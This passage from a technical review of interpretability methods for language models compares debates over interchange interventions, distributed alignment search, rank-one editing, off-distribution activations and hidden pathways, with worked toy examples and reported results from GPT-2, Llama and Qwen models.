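changes the layer's output at that token by exactly the same amount. The edit also acts on every other token, but in their experiments this made almost no difference to the answers. If an MLP contains a disconnected direction that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from other subjects and a dormant direction that can produce "Rome", a rank-one edit can connect the two, whether or not the layer stores the tower's location.

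They tested the idea in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction to replace one answer with the other. At many layers, intervening along these directions changed most of the facts, but swapping the whole MLP activation or only its row-space part had almost no effect. They also approximated ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction, which worked well in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the null-space part from these interventions, less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability remained.

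An edit that uses a dormant pathway can still succeed, because its purpose is to change the model. But its success doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues similarly conclude that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions, and that a result from one doesn't automatically confirm a result from the other. The evidence for the dormant-pathway mechanism comes from GPT-2 XL, so the mechanism explains the results in GPT-J only if the two models are alike in this respect.

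### Wu and colleagues' reply

Wu and colleagues agree that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how networks represent information that interpretability methods ought to find. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, so the two sides overlap.

Their main objection is that the null-space test also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the network with three hidden units, the third unit, (0, 0, 1), is supposed to be the faithful direction. But its null-space part is not zero:

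(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first vector is in the null space, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, Δ = (4, 0, 4). Swapping along the remaining part then gives

(1, 0, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (1, 0.32, 1.16)

output = 2 × 0.32 + 1.16 = 1.8

The full swap gave 5, so removing the null-space part eliminated 80% of the effect. By this test, the accepted direction looks like an illusion.

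However, this result depends on whether the vector is rescaled. The swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and removing the null-space part shortened the vector to about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code restores the length to 1, and they expect this to make the discrepancy larger. In this network, rescaling instead removes the discrepancy, since a swap along the rescaled vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, gives an output of exactly 5.

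The same calculation for other directions shows that neither version of the test works here:

| Direction | Activation after the full swap | Output | Output without the null-space part | The same, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| "Illusory" direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Direction of natural variation, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

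Without rescaling, the accepted direction does worse on the test than the illusory one. The third direction does worst, even though swapping along it produces exactly the activation that an input of 5 would produce. With rescaling, all three pass because the network has only one output. Its row space is therefore a single line, and a swap along that line copies the source's output.

The rescaled test is more useful in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 numbers. Suppose a swap along v changes the layer's output exactly as copying the whole activation would, so that (v · Δ) Wv = WΔ. Then v_row must point along the row-space part of Δ, and a swap along the rescaled v_row also changes the output by WΔ. Such a direction therefore can't fail the rescaled test just because it has a large null-space part. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% in GPT-2 Small is not the kind of artifact that Wu and colleagues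 found in the toy network.

Their broader point about geometry still holds. The activations that inputs can produce form only part of activation space, and the variation among them need not be orthogonal to the null space. In the toy network, the activations lie along (1, 0, 1), and the disconnected first unit contributes half of that vector's squared length. A direction can therefore encode a variable that the network uses and still have a substantial component in the null space.

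### Is a 4.2% success rate evidence of anything?

Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the MLP direction changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of swaps, in a model that answers about 92% of the prompts correctly. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and contrast it with accuracies of around 85% in their earlier study of how Alpaca, another language model, solves a simple reasoning task.

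They also object to the logit-difference measure. If an intervention lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the remaining probability, the logit difference falls by about 50% while the model's behavior barely changes. This is true, but GPT-2 Small started much further from even odds. Its average logit difference was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the correct name, and a 46.7% decrease leaves odds of about 6 to 1.

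Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several heads normally send the position together. Three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. One of Wu and colleagues' own experiments supports this argument. When they applied DAS separately to each attention head in layer 8, every head had an interchange accuracy of 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-Inhibition Heads. A single component can therefore have a low accuracy and still contribute to the task.

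The two groups' measurements agree well. In Wu and colleagues' replication, DAS reached an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, about 48% in the output of the layer's attention heads, 4% in the MLP's hidden activation, and 0% in the MLP's output. Both groups conclude that the attention heads supply the position and that the MLP contributes little or nothing. They disagree about whether a partial effect in the MLP is a reason for caution about DAS or too weak to count as a finding.

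### The experiment on single facts

In the factual recall experiment, the swaps often changed the answer outright, so Wu and colleagues object to the training and testing rather than to low accuracy. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of prompts only has to produce the source's answer. It supports only a trivial causal model that always returns that answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

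This is a strong objection to using such a direction to explain how the model recalls locations. It matters less for the comparison with rank-one editing, since ROME also changes one fact at a time. It does not apply to indirect object identification, where the test used new names and a new template. Makelov and colleagues themselves write in the conference version of their paper that the effect appears to be strongest when the method overfits to a small dataset.

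Wu and colleagues also criticize the argument that natural inputs differ more along the null-space part of the MLP direction than along the row-space part. They point out that an activation can correlate strongly with a concept without having a causal role. But Makelov and colleagues also tested for a causal role by removing the null-space part and measuring the effect on the output.

### The roles depend on the choice of axes

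Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty. Their toy network looks different if one describes its hidden activation with other axes. Take the three orthogonal directions

d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2, d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6, d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

For an input x, the activation (x, 0, x) has these projections, and the network gives them these weights:

| Direction | Projection of the activation | Weight in the output | Contribution |
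|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | x/√2 | √2 | x |
| d₂ | −3x/√6 | 0 | 0 |
| d₃ | 0 | √3 | 0 |

The roles have changed places. The "illusory" direction d₁ now carries the input to the output, d₂ is disconnected, and d₃ is dormant. The original third unit is a mixture of the last two:

(0, 0, 1) = −(2/√6) d₂ + (1/√3) d₃

With these axes, swapping the third unit succeeds by using a disconnected direction to activate a dormant one. The network's behavior doesn't favor either description. The activations don't either, since swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and no input produces that or (3, 2, 1).

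Wu and colleagues describe the network using different axes, keeping the third unit and replacing the first two with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The three contributions to the output are then x, −x and x, so the network computes x − x + x. Swapping in the source's value for either positive copy of x, while leaving the other two terms unchanged, produces the source's answer. On this view, the "illusory" direction gives a second correct description of the network.

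The same reading is possible for GPT-2. Its MLP might contain two directions that both carry the position and normally cancel each other, and the swap might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it less likely for three reasons. The effect also appears in an MLP with random weights. It seems unlikely that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. And since most known circuits use only a few components, it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task.

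They also argue that GPT-2 has natural boundaries that the toy network lacks. The MLP direction would look like the normal carrier of the position only if we chose axes that mix the MLP's hidden activation with signals that bypass the MLP. Attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, so mixing them would probably give a less useful explanation. This assumption is reasonable, but it comes from earlier research on the components, not from the swap itself.

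### Which points each side establishes

Makelov and colleagues show that a swap can produce the right output without using the pathway that carries the variable on natural inputs. The toy network proves this if we accept its units as the parts of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small provides an example in a real model, though the swap is only partly effective. The strongest evidence in GPT-2 Small is that the MLP sends a signal after the swap that it barely sends otherwise, and that random weights work just as well.

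Wu and colleagues show that a direction isn't necessarily illusory just because part of it lies in the null space, and that a swap trained and tested on one pair of facts explains very little. They also show that some of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Both directions in the toy network support a correct causal model if the model only has to predict how the network responds to a given set of swaps. If the model also has to identify the route the computation takes without intervention, researchers need to decide which components count as separate parts before they can choose between the directions.

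For researchers who want the second kind of explanation, Makelov and colleagues recommend applying DAS to the residual stream instead of the inside of an MLP. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a given token has to pass through the residual stream, so a signal can't bypass a swap there as it can bypass an MLP. They also recommend checks beyond the output, such as identifying which components write to a direction and which use it. Wu and colleagues likewise traced the position through the separate components of each layer, so both groups looked beyond the final answer to find where GPT-2 Small carries the variable.

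## Activations that no natural input produces

In the toy network with three hidden units, both disputed swaps gave an activation that no input produces. Grant and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that interventions often create such activations. A network's later layers were trained only on natural activations, so their response to an off-distribution activation may be poor evidence of how they normally compute.

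### Combining parts of two natural activations

Suppose that natural activations have two numbers and fill a disc of radius r around a center c. Take a source activation and a base activation on the edge of the disc:

source = c + (r, 0) and base = c + (0, r)

An intervention that copies the first number from the source and keeps the second from the base gives the point c + (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the center, so it lies outside the disc.

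Most swaps are less extreme. If the source and the base are random points in an evenly filled disc, about 9.5% of swaps land outside it. But Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes keeps every swap inside. There, the possible values of each coordinate don't depend on the others. In any other convex shape, some values never occur together, and a swap can combine them. The same reasoning applies along the directions that DAS swaps.

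Swapping part of an activation can create one that no input produces, as the toy network shows. Wu and colleagues wrote that interchange interventions stay among the activations that inputs can produce "by construction", but at the chosen site this is guaranteed only if the researcher copies the whole activation.

Grant and colleagues also looked for divergence, their word for this departure from natural activations, in three common methods:

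- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They used the same model.
- Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap, came from an earlier study of a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

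Grant and colleagues measured divergence by the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance one has to move the points in one set to turn it into another. For all three methods, the changed activations were farther from the natural ones than a matched set of natural activations was. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid or the conclusions drawn from them wrong.

### A decision made by a silent unit

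To show how divergence can mislead, they constructed a small circuit that sorts activations into class A and class B. It multiplies an activation of four numbers by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. The rows of W are

(0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1)

and b = (−0.5, −0.5, 0). This gives three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

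u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs produce only four activations, two for each class. The class averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the difference vector is

(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

Mean-difference patching adds this vector to the class B activations.

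| Activation | Values | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

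The patch is effective in both cases because it makes both scores positive. But in case 1, the whole score of 0.5 comes from u₃, which is zero for every natural activation. Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway*, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output under an intervention. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the patch had recreated what makes the circuit choose class A. In case 2, the effect runs through u₁, which class A does use, but the score would be zero without the 0.5 left over in the fourth position, which is a position that is always zero in class A.

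As a check, they suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point on the line between the two class A activations. That point is the average of the two and has a score of zero, so the effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But the check is less specific than it seems, because it also removes the effect in case 2, where the hidden pathway is silent. The average is itself an activation that no input produces, and the circuit doesn't classify it as A, so an average of natural activations can fail to behave like any of them.

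### A change that stays dormant

The hidden pathway can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number v that comes from the context. Slightly simplified, the scores are

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, B = 0.25, C = u₃ + v − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins ties with B.

| Activation | Scores at v = 0.5 | Answer | Scores at v = 1 | Answer |
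|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (0.25, 0.25, −0.5) | A | (0.25, 0.25, 0) | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0.25, −0.5) | B | (0, 0.25, 0) | B |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.25, 0.25, 0) | A | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | C |

At v = 0.5 the patch does what the researcher wants, with no sign of a problem. At v = 1 the same patch gives C, although every natural activation still gives A or B. This happens because u₃ contributes to C as well as to A, so after the patch a modest change in context is enough for C to win. On natural activations, C wins only when v is above 1.25, but after the patch it wins from 0.75.

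Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioral change*. Ruling it out would require testing every context, which is infeasible. They recommend that researchers test interventions in several contexts and report any divergence outside the null space.

### When divergence is harmless

Divergence within the null space of the next matrix is harmless to that matrix's output. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any later computation ψ. For a set X of activations, the *behavioral null space* contains every vector v for which

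ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

If ψ is the rest of the network, adding such a vector leaves the output unchanged for all of X. The choice of X matters because a vector can leave the output unchanged in the contexts a researcher tested but change it in others, as dormant changes do.

Divergence can also be harmless when the network uses only part of a variable's value. Suppose an activation holds two variables, a and b, that rise together on natural inputs, as in (1, 0.5) and (4, 2), and the network uses only the sign of b. Copying b from the first activation into the second gives (4, 0.5), which never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because b is still positive. The divergence is therefore not evidence against a claim about which directions hold a and b.

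In their conference talk, Grant and colleagues illustrated how harm depends on the claim by contrasting claiming to have found *a* computational pathway that does something with claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. In the small circuit, u₃ is a pathway to class A, but natural inputs use a different one.

The contrast also helps with the dispute over the toy network. In another of their examples, the output is

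y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so only h₃ and h₄ matter. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes 1 − 3 + ½ + ½ = −1. This is exactly the source's output, although h₃ and h₄ haven't changed. Grant and colleagues regard it as the wrong mechanism. Wu and colleagues accepted a swap that relies on the same kind of cancellation as a second correct description of the toy network. Both can be right if the second description is about a pathway that could produce the answer. Like Makelov and colleagues, Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

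### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train interventions to produce natural activations. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the values the swap should produce, and average them. If the swap should make the subject of "the boy with the keys" plural, suitable activations would come from sentences like "the boys with the keys". The average, h_CL, is the *counterfactual latent vector*, and the loss for a changed activation ĥ is

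L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is low when they are close together and point the same way. The researchers add it to the ordinary DAS loss, with a weight ε:

L_total = ε L_CL + L_DAS

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model from the Boundless DAS study, where the model's task is to judge whether a price lies in a given range. With small values of ε, IIA stayed the same or rose slightly while the earth mover's distance fell, so the original DAS solution was more divergent than necessary.

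For a more controlled test, they made artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes, and trained a small network to classify them. Here they replaced the DAS loss with the new loss, applied only along the directions that hold the variables. The distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was 99.7% with the DAS loss and 99.9% with the new one.

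They then tested whether lower divergence helps directions transfer to new data. They divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, trained directions on one group and evaluated them on the other. Directions trained with the new loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the other group, and accuracy was about 0.34 percentage points lower for each additional 0.01 of divergence. But the runs used three different training objectives, which may differ in more than divergence, so the correlation doesn't show that divergence itself caused the lower accuracy.

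Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and that even a small remaining divergence can activate a hidden pathway. They tested the modified version only in simple artificial settings, and they have no general method for deciding whether a given divergence is harmful.

The definition of h_CL creates two further difficulties. First, in the small circuit, if class is the only variable, h_CL for class A is the average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit assigns to class B. Second, there are sometimes no examples to average. RAVEL's test requires a Paris that is in Japan but still French-speaking, and no real city fits that description. Grant and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in the 7B experiment, where the existing dataset contained few suitable examples, so they had to generate new ones.

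### Following the shape of natural activations

Other researchers try to keep interventions natural by learning the shape of the region that natural activations occupy. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers form a loop, with the days in order. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through these averages and moved the activation from one day to another either along the curve or in a straight line.

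The model's probabilities shifted through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbors along the straight line. In some of the four tasks, unrelated tokens together became more likely than any single answer near the middle of the line. Every point on that line is a weighted average of natural activations, so this is evidence from a real model that averaging can lead away from natural behavior. The evidence is only about outputs, though, and a natural-looking sequence of answers doesn't prove that the model reached them by its usual mechanism.

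The curve matters more for larger interventions. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial activations and found that straight-line steering pushed them further from the natural region as curvature and steering strength increased. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) avoids assuming a particular shape by training on activations a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images. The diffusion model can then keep steered activations close to natural ones.

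### Distance does not identify the wrong mechanism

Distance from natural activations would be a useful warning sign if unnatural activations were the main danger. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses it as one. It flags a patched activation when its Mahalanobis distance, which is scaled by the natural spread in each direction, is above 2. It then labels the divergence "pernicious" if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect size, and "harmless" otherwise.

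Both thresholds are questionable. The usual Mahalanobis distance grows with the number of dimensions, and for 896-dimensional natural activations it would typically be about √896 ≈ 30. Unless the distance is rescaled, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every activation, including natural ones. The second threshold applies only to the size of the effect, so any sufficiently effective off-distribution patch is labeled pernicious, whichever pathway it uses.

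In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested distance from natural activations in models where they could check how an intervention succeeded. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they don't change the models' answers. Switching them off after an intervention shows whether its success depended on them. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

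They compared several detectors on successful interventions only:

- Nearest-neighbor distance measures how far the changed activation is from the closest natural one.
- Grant and colleagues' algorithm isolates the off-distribution part of the change, adds it to other natural activations, and checks whether the output changes.
- Range clamping reruns the intervention with later MLP units held within the range they have in natural runs with the same answer. If much of the decision disappears, it depended on unusual activity.
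- Clamping with projection first moves the later layers' activations toward similar natural ones.

The table gives the range of scores across models and tasks. A score is the probability that the detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Some planted pathways push individual units outside their natural range, while others keep every unit within its range and make only the combination unusual.

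| Detector | Units outside their range | Only the combination unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Range clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping with projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Scores well below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the decision after a small, ordinary-looking change, while a genuine success often takes a larger one. The high scores for clamping in the middle column are partly to be expected, because clamping targets exactly the kind of activity that those pathways produce. No detector reliably passed the harder test in the last column.

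DAS often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed units outside their range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful swaps depended mostly on them. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers, whereas the counterfactual latent loss acts where the swap takes place. The penalty reduced the share of successes that depended mostly on the planted pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It worked much less well when they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the information. Fewer swaps then succeeded, and at least 92% of those that did still used the planted pathway.

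In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on units outside their natural range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, again with DAS barred from the main directions, where 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended heavily on such units in one setting. Liu and Chen call these candidates because the true mechanism is unknown. In the planted models, the same check detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed units outside their range, but at most 2.6% of those that relied only on unusual combinations. The low rates for standard interventions are therefore evidence only against pathways that push units outside their range.

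### Unnatural activations as deliberate tests

Some questions about a mechanism can't be answered with natural activations alone. Suppose one attention head outputs a number a, a later head outputs b, and b = 2a on every natural input. In the base run, a = 1 and b = 2. The table compares three hypotheses about how the network's answer, y, depends on the two heads.

| State | (a, b) | y = b | y = 2a | y = b + (a − 1)(b − 2a) |
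|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a and let b recompute | (3, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch b alone | (1, 5) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Patch both | (3, 5) | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The first state is a natural combination, so all three hypotheses predict the same result there. Patching b alone rules out either y = 2a or both of the other hypotheses. Only patching both heads can distinguish y = b from the hypothesis that the heads interact. An intervention that always keeps b equal to 2a cannot show which head the answer depends on.

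Kadu and colleagues formalize this argument. An experiment can distinguish two hypotheses only if they differ at some state the experiment reaches. The paper assumes idealized linear connections and hypotheses that are polynomials of degree three or less. Under these assumptions, they show that patching one site at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of the hypothesis space when there are two sites and 71.4% when there are five. Patching the sites jointly, with at least four values at each, can distinguish all of these hypotheses.

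They used such combinations to study two kinds of head from the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 Small. They wanted to know whether a Name Mover Head's effect on the answer stays the same after an S-Inhibition Head changes. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the S-Inhibition Head outputs u and the Name Mover Head outputs v, and let 0 stand for a head's output in the base run. The change in the effect is

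T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

Measuring T, the interaction between the two heads' outputs, requires holding the Name Mover Head's output fixed while the S-Inhibition Head changes, which ordinary patching generally doesn't do. In the median run, T was 2.62% of the Name Mover Head's typical effect, but the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. The changes were again small on 24 new prompts. The two heads' outputs therefore contribute almost additively in these tests. Kadu and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because their comparison with other heads was inconclusive.

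Unlike the mean-difference patch, such a test uses an unnatural state that researchers choose because the hypotheses imply different results there. They don't infer from a correct answer that the network normally passes through that state. The result may still apply only to that state. In the three-hypothesis example, the interaction term is zero whenever b = 2a, so it would never affect the network on natural inputs, but it would matter to someone who wants to predict the effect of changing both heads.

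## When a learned part has more effect than the whole activation

Researchers often take a larger effect on the output as better evidence that they have found the part of an activation that holds a variable. Some learned directions have a larger effect than the whole activation, which is surprising because the activation contains them. In *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of grammatical tasks, single directions trained with DAS typically had two to three times the effect of copying the entire activation. In GPT-2 Small, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had more effect than the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz ask whether the additional effect comes from the network or from the way DAS chooses the direction.

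### Total effect, whole-state effect and the effect of a direction

They measure effects by the logit difference z, here the score of the source run's answer minus that of the base run's answer, and define three quantities:

- The *total effect* T is the change in z when the source input replaces the whole base input, so T = z(source) − z(base).
- The *whole-state effect* G is the change in z when the researchers copy the entire activation at one site from the source run.
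- e(d) is the change in z when they swap only the component along a direction d at that site.

In the Eiffel Tower example, z was −4 in the base run and +5 in the source run, so T = 9. A swap that brings z to +20 has an effect of 24, or about 2.7 times T.

Whole-state patching is a useful reference because it involves no training and transfers only what the network computed at the site in the source run. At the *readout* (the activation at the last token after the last layer), G equals T because the output depends only on that activation. Copying every position in a layer at once also makes G equal T.

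At a single token in an earlier layer, G is usually smaller than T, since later layers still take information from the other tokens of the base run. But G can also be larger. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, copying the activations at the adjective and the verb of a film review gave a G of about 120% of T at two layers. The effect of a learned part at such a site should therefore be compared with G, not T.

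### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of z with respect to the activation. To first order, which means treating z as a straight-line function of the activation, adding a vector v changes z by w · v. Whole-state patching adds Δ, and a swap along a direction d of length 1 adds (d · Δ) d. The effects are therefore

G ≈ w · Δ

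e(d) ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

Now split the activation space into orthogonal directions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ. Together, their components make up all of Δ, so

e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … + e(dₙ) ≈ w · Δ ≈ G

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the other parts have a negative total effect, meaning they push the output back toward the base answer.

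Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two numbers. The change is Δ = (1, 0), so the two runs differ only in the first number. The gradient is w = (1, 1), so the output depends equally on both numbers. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w, at (0.924, 0.383). Its effect is

e(d) = (0.924 + 0.383) × 0.924 = 1.207

The table compares it with other directions and adds a second case, where the gradient is (0, 1) and the output depends only on the second number.

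| Swapped part | Change to the activation | Effect if w = (1, 1) | Effect if w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 | 0.354 |
| (−0.383, 0.924), the remainder | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 | −0.354 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

The direction (1, 0) isolates the difference between the runs perfectly and has an effect of exactly 1, so a larger effect is not a sign of better isolation. The direction with an effect of 1.207 has a larger effect only because it also raises the second number by 0.354, although that number is the same in both runs. Copying the remainder lowers the second number by the same amount, so copying the whole activation leaves it unchanged.

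If the gradient is (0, 1), copying the whole activation has no effect, but swapping only the component along (0.707, 0.707) has an effect of 0.5. The first number is disconnected and the second is dormant, so this is a swap through a dormant direction.

### How large the excess can be

The possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. For a direction at an angle φ from Δ toward w,

e(d) ≈ |w| |Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ)

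This is largest when φ = θ/2. Dividing by G ≈ |w| |Δ| cos θ gives

largest e(d) / G = (1 + 1/cos θ) / 2

The ratio is 1 at 0°, so no direction can have more effect than the whole activation. It is 1.207 at 45°, the angle in the example, and 1.5 at 60°. It is about 3.3 at 79.7°, the median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured at the readout on tasks where every pair of prompts has the same two possible answers. Most of the difference between two natural activations is thus nearly at right angles to the direction that determines the answer, so a direction can have a much larger effect than the whole activation. The angle measured on training pairs predicted the largest effect on test pairs with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which caps its logits and fits the approximation less well.

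The formula assumes that the gradient has the same direction for all the pairs. If it doesn't, even the best single direction can have less effect than the whole activation. Suppose one pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and another has w = Δ = (0, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1 on each, but copying along any single direction has an average effect of only 0.5. Indirect object identification with twenty different names behaves like this. No single direction exceeded T in any model, but subspaces of 16 or more dimensions did in every model tested.

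### Changing only the training objective

A method won't necessarily find a part that has more effect than the whole activation, even if one exists. Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish methods by what their training objectives require of the part's effect.

DAS usually minimizes the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability of the source run's answer. This loss keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the swap has matched the source run. Suppose the logit difference z is 2 in the source run and only the two answers have any probability. A swap that matches the source run then has a loss of −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13, and one that raises z to 4 has a loss of about 0.02. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to maximize the logit difference, which rewards a larger effect without limit.

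Other objectives have a target. For example, the squared error (e(d) − T)² is lowest when the effect equals T, so it penalizes overshooting. CDAS (Bao et al., 2026) keeps DAS's swap but trains it to reproduce the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the intervened run's distribution and the source run's, which is zero when they are identical. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Bao and colleagues argue that objectives that maximize a probability tend to overfit, and that matching the distribution is a weaker but more faithful signal.

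With a third group of methods, researchers choose the part without measuring the effect of the swap. For example, they can take the difference between the average activations of two classes, or the direction of a linear probe.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives at the readout, where they know that G equals T. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, which gave 1,168 usable combinations. In 1,124 of these, they found a single direction whose effect was reliably above T. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124, and its median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 T. Training from the same initial directions with the squared error aimed at T gave effects that were a median of 3.0% away from T. The median effect of CDAS in each model was also close to T, between 0.91 and 1.06 T, but individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95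 T.

The 28 exceptions also fit this explanation. In 27 of them, the base run's answer was "ever", which the models gave a probability well under 1%. A swap can increase z by lowering the score of "ever", but this barely reduces the cross-entropy when "ever" is already so improbable. DAS therefore missed much of the available effect. In the remaining case, one of three training runs lagged far behind, and more training brought the effect above T.

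The problem persists in larger models. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B, the largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of T, grew by a median of 18% across tasks, and the effect of DAS grew by 9%.

### Could the larger effect come from better isolation?

The remainder might push the output back because the two prompts may also differ in a second variable that favors the base answer. Whole-state patching would then copy this opposing influence too, while patching only a direction that isolates the target variable would leave it out. In that case, the direction's larger effect would be a sign of better isolation.

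Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with subject–verb agreement. In CausalGym's pairs, both the noun and its number can change, as from "senators" to "minister". They built new pairs that change only the number, such as "senators" and "senator". On these pairs, DAS reached between 1.20 and 2.14 T in the median task, depending on the model, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 T on the original pairs. The excess over T didn't shrink, although it should have if the change of noun had been reducing the whole-state effect. DAS exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00 T. The new pairs can't rule out every confound, because a plural noun also has a different form from a singular one.

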